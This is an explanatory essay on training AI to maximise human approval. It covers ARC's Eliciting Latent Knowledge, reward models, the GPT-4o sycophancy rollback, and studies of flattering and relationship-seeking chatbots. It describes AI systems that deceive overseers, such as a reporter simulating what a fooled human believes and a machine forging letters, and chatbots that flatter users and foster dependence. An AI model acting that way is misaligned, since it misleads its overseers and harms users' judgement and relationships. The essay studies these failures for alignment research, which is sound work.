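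Hibbard argues that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the machine would never cause it, or do anything else that a large majority abhors. The argument is fairly convincing for extinction, since a visitor would notice that a world had no people in it, but much weaker for anything a visitor could overlook. Hibbard says that exploring a future isn't the same as living in it, and that he can't prove his design avoids all unintended behaviour. The design would also require calculations far beyond any practical computer.

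### Asking about plans in advance

A simpler remedy is for the machine to describe what it plans to do and let people decide. A parent who hears "I will forge letters from your child" can reject the plan at once. This would prevent many concealed failures, because people can spot a deception in the plan that they would miss in the results.

Wentworth thinks this would work for people with perfect models of the world and unlimited time to think, but real people can't foresee everything a plan will cause. They may also be mistaken about how the world works, or lack the concepts to understand the plan. He gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to people who lived before modern science. A similar difficulty would arise today if a machine proposed ten thousand financial trades that each looked harmless but together would bankrupt a town.

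A machine that searches for the plan people will like best also has a reason to make its plans persuasive. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an earlier essay in a series by Demski, discusses machines that seek approval for each action separately instead of planning to maximise approval overall. Seeking approval this way removes much of the incentive to manipulate people over time. But these machines would rely on a learned model of what people approve of, and Demski asks how anyone could trust that model.

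### Asking what the machine knows

A machine that can predict the results of a deception may contain the information needed to expose it. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to extract such information.

The report's main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, and a camera films the diamond. The AI includes a predictor, which has learned to forecast what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People choose actions for which the forecast shows the diamond still in place. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally even though its forecast showed the diamond safely in the vault.

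ARC's idea was to train a "reporter", a component that would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Engineers would train it on cases where people know the answer. But a reporter can get all of these cases right either by translating what the predictor represents or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happens | Answer from translating the predictor | Answer from simulating a person's belief |
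|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and the camera shows it | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty stand | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows a picture of it | It is gone | It is there |

The answers differ only in the bottom row. If people are fooled in such cases, they will label the diamond as safe, and training will favour the reporter that simulates their beliefs. The parent's letters have the same structure, with the child in place of the diamond. ARC considered a series of training methods and, for each one, described a possible situation in which it would fail. These were worst cases, so a method could fail ARC's test and still work on real systems.

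Experiments on language models have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked inside models for a signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, as a signal for truth should. They needed no human labels, and answers based on the signal were often more accurate than the model's own output. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that many signals besides truth are consistent in this way. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method could detect her opinion instead of the truth, which is close to the mistake that ARC feared.

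Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared, then tried to read the correct answers from the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89 per cent of the performance lost when the name appeared, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to develop the method. The second result is encouraging because people will most need such methods for questions they can't answer themselves. But the researchers knew all the answers and had created the errors deliberately. The method might fail on a model that was rewarded in training for answers people would believe.

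People were still discussing the underlying problem in 2026, when *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June) and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (August) both linked to Wentworth's essay. Better concepts have made it easier to ask a machine whether the child is well, but either kind of reporter could give a fluent answer, and nobody has shown how to tell which one did when people can't check the facts.

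## Assistants trained on user approval

Companies train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their answers. A second neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict this approval, and engineers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Of the systems in wide use, these chatbots come closest to maximising predicted satisfaction, and researchers have begun to measure how this training affects users.

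### From ratings to a reward model

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual first step. Researchers have a language model write two replies to the same prompt, then ask a person, or sometimes another language model, which reply is better.

Suppose a man skipped his sister's birthday dinner because he was tired, and asks a chatbot whether he should apologise. The chatbot could give a flattering reply, F, that he needed the rest and did nothing wrong, or a candid reply, C, that his sister was probably hurt and he should ring her. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer F.

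The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r. A common formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers F to C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(F) − r(C))).

The scores are arbitrary at first. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. For this pair alone, the best fit is r(F) − r(C) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probability, so a score shows only how a reply compares with other replies to the same prompt.

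After training on many thousands of such pairs, the network can score replies that nobody has rated. If it has learned that raters like reassurance, it will give a high score to a reassuring reply about a missed wedding.

The chatbot then learns from these scores. Engineers have the model write replies, score them, and update the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. This process can turn a modest majority among raters into a large change in behaviour. If nothing else restrains it, the chatbot will end up giving reply F almost every time, although 40 per cent of raters preferred C.

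### What a rating contains

Like a satisfaction predictor, a reward model learns from people's reactions and ranks new options by the reaction it predicts. But the reaction it predicts is a judgement of a reply, not a feeling about an outcome. Raters judge reply F moments after reading it, before anyone knows whether the sister will forgive her brother. They may also be strangers to him, in which case the score reflects what people in general approve of.

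A rating also mixes at least three things: how much the person enjoys the reply, how good they judge it to be, and how much they endorse being answered that way. Suppose the man scores both replies on each of these from 0 to 10, and his rating of each reply is the average of its three scores.

| Reply | Enjoyment | Judged quality | Endorsement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
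| Candid | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The reward model receives identical ratings for the flattering reply and the candid one, and it can't recover the separate scores for how much the user enjoyed each reply and how well it matched his opinion of how he ought to be answered. If he is upset and enjoyment counts double, the flattering reply gets 6.75 and the candid one 5.25, although that opinion hasn't changed.

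Asking only about endorsement wouldn't solve every problem, because the ratings in all three columns depend on what the rater knows. If the parent asked an assistant for news of the distant child and got a letter without realizing it was forged, the parent would give it top marks in every column.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

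OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a candid reply scores 2 points higher than a flattering one, and three changes each move the difference 0.8 points in the flattering reply's favour. The candid reply still scores higher after any two changes, but after all three the flattering one leads by 0.4 points.

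OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's other evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, finished the release on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version three days later.

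This is weak evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things together, published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. It is better evidence about the release decision, in which OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than a warning that proved correct. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem, so people who like individual replies may still object to the pattern after seeing enough of them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

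### Flattery that people rate highly

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects people's judgement. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so current models may do better or worse.

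The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

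| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Sycophancy raised quality ratings by about 9 to 15 per cent and lowered people's willingness to make amends by 10 to 28 per cent. In the first and third experiments, it made people 13 per cent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

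Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so many who rated them highly seem to have mistaken the flattery for good advice. They rated a reply lower when they thought a machine had written it, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, without a neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The result for real conflicts is also harder to interpret than the others, because some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and being more willing to apologise wouldn't then be better judgement. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that the researchers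 deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts.

In the imagined conflicts, the replies that made participants surer of themselves got higher ratings, even though other people had already judged the participants' behaviour to be wrong. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to score such replies higher. An effect of half a point on a seven-point scale is small, but training can exploit any consistent difference.

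### A month with a friendly chatbot

Cheng and colleagues studied reactions to a single reply or conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, by adjusting its internal activity, and randomly assigned one to each participant. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have emotions and talked about itself as a new friend might. The most relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

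After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Over the month, they found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but not significantly more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3). A company would have had reason to choose a relationship-seeking version if it asked users which chatbot they liked, but not if it asked which was more helpful.

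The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement ratings also shrank over time, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Ratings of single conversations, which developers typically use for training, would therefore have overstated how engaging people would find these versions after a month.

Meanwhile, some signs of attachment grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues used as a measure of wanting. Sadness rose in all groups, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions. This sadness could be a sign of healthy affection, and it differs from the cue-driven wanting that Berridge measures in rats. But participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, which would be surprising in a deepening friendship.

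About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some would have done so with any version, but the researchers estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced about 4 additional cases per 100 people. Among people who also discussed emotional and personal topics, the estimate was about 9 per 100.

Participants' moods improved slightly more after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ measurably in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or in loneliness and social connection. Four weeks may be too short for benefits or harms to appear.

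### Rare cases in ordinary use

Experiments can't show how often chatbots weaken people's judgement in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It estimates that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a potential for severe "reality distortion", in which a user could come away with badly mistaken beliefs, and about 300,000 in which the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Rates of actual harm were lower than rates of potential harm.

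A rate of 76,000 in 100 million is about one in 1,300, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 47 per cent chance of containing no such case. The risk was also lowest in technical subjects such as software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The average rating across all conversations could therefore be very high whatever happened to the people most at risk.

### Aiming at well-being instead

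Some researchers conclude that machines should aim at people's well-being, because approval and preference are misleading. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call for AI that remains safe and actively supports "human and ecological flourishing". They take flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and expect it to vary between people and cultures. They hope a positive goal would steer models away from faults such as sycophancy, which developers now tend to correct one at a time, sometimes only after these faults have caused harm.

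A machine that measures flourishing by the parent's answers will get the same result whether the letters are real or forged. If it uses the facts instead, it can count writing to a forger as a loss for the parent. But suppose the child is ill and writes the letters personally, hiding the illness out of kindness. The parent's own life is then going almost as well as before, even though the parent hasn't got what they wanted.

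A machine that counted everyone's flourishing would still rate the outcome as bad, because the child is doing badly. But it would reach the right answer without considering the parent's preference, so it could go wrong when a preference has little to do with anyone's flourishing. For example, it might give no weight to an artist's wish for her work to become famous after her death.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, emphasise that AI systems change what people want. The UK study gives this some support, since a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points out of 100. Kanwal and Tran propose that a machine should aim at a person's "true experienced well-being" over time, which they define as including both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. This definition doesn't settle the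 case of the letters, because "experienced" suggests that the real and forged letters are equally good, but "satisfaction of preferences" favours the real ones if it means fulfilment. The machine would also have to estimate this well-being from the parent's behaviour, feedback and language, which are the same in both worlds.

Their proposal handles the forgery much better because it also restricts how a machine may pursue its goal. One rule forbids it to increase the expected error in factual beliefs that influence a person's preferences. Suppose the child is ill, and a forged letter raises the parent's confidence that the child is well from 50 to 90 per cent. One standard measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, which here is zero. The error rises from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.9² = 0.81, so the machine may not forge the letter, however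 happy it would make the parent. (The belief does influence the parent's preferences, since a parent who feared the worst would want to travel to the child.)

The same rule doesn't require a machine to expose somebody else's forgery. If the parent is already 90 per cent confident, silence leaves the error at 0.81. Kanwal and Tran say only that a system *may* help correct such errors when it has reliable evidence.

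Two of their other rules apply to the billionaire's pill, which makes people want the new life he offers them. One requires people to endorse the course of events afterwards, which those who took the pill would do. The other limits how far and how fast a machine may shift someone's preferences relative to some baseline, and with a sensible baseline it would exclude the pill. In both examples, the protection comes from the restrictions, not from the choice of well-being as the goal.

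### Recording why people want things

Other researchers think the problem is that AI developers have an underdeveloped account of what people value. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent never defined or described values, while 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. The reviewers often disagreed about how to classify a paper. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not much more than chance would produce when most answers are the same. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers, most of them about training on human feedback, so reliance on preferences is probably more common in the sample than in the field as a whole.

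Smart and colleagues build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The paper rejects the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that matching AI to data about people's preferences will make it safe. It calls for richer models of how people with limited time and attention weigh up their values and act on them.

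*Full-Stack Alignment* adds that a ranking of options has no practical way to record people's reasons. Somebody might value health so that she can be there for her children, or honesty because it makes trust possible. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would include such reasons and separate lasting values from things like addictions and passing fads.

A thick model would handle the forged letters well. If it recorded that the parent values letters because they bring news of how the child is, a machine could work out that a faked photograph or an imitated phone call would be no better than a forged letter. A bare ranking of real letters above forged ones also gets the original case right, but it doesn't cover the phone call. The example therefore counts against relying on preferences formed without knowing the facts, as ratings often are, but not against every use of preferences.

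A machine with such a model would still need evidence about the child. *Full-Stack Alignment* also concedes that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran complain that it describes good alignment without giving a method for training a machine to achieve it. The two approaches are compatible, however, and Matija Franklin co-authored both *Positive Alignment* and *Full-Stack Alignment*.

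### The objection from paternalism

Any machine that aims at something other than what people approve of may overrule them. The man who skipped the dinner might want sympathy and have no interest in becoming a better brother. If the chatbot lectures him anyway, its designers have imposed their idea of a good life on him. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn that a system meant to encourage flourishing could contain hidden assumptions about what is good, push people towards a narrow set of values and present the pushing as kindness.

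They answer by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A user can authorise a system to help her act in line with her longer-term goals, as the drinker might ask an assistant to remind her why she stopped. Another user can choose a system that simply follows instructions. They oppose a designer setting or enforcing such goals on people's behalf.

This answer works well for people who know what kind of help they want. It is less convincing when the same distortion that affects ratings can also affect the choice of assistant. In the sycophancy experiments, people trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so many might choose flattery again and sincerely describe it as honest advice. A company could instead ask users, before any quarrel, whether they want to be told when they seem to be in the wrong. It could also show them a flattering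 and a candid reply side by side and explain how each was produced. If most people still chose flattery, the case for overriding them would have to rest on the harm to others, such as the sister waiting for an apology.

Consent also complicates the rule against increasing false beliefs. Suppose a seriously ill woman asks her assistant to withhold bad news and tell her she is recovering. The rule allows the assistant to keep quiet about her test results, but not to tell her the lie she asked for. Anyone who thinks she is entitled to that lie will find the rule paternalistic. The parent's case is easier because the parent never agreed to forged letters.
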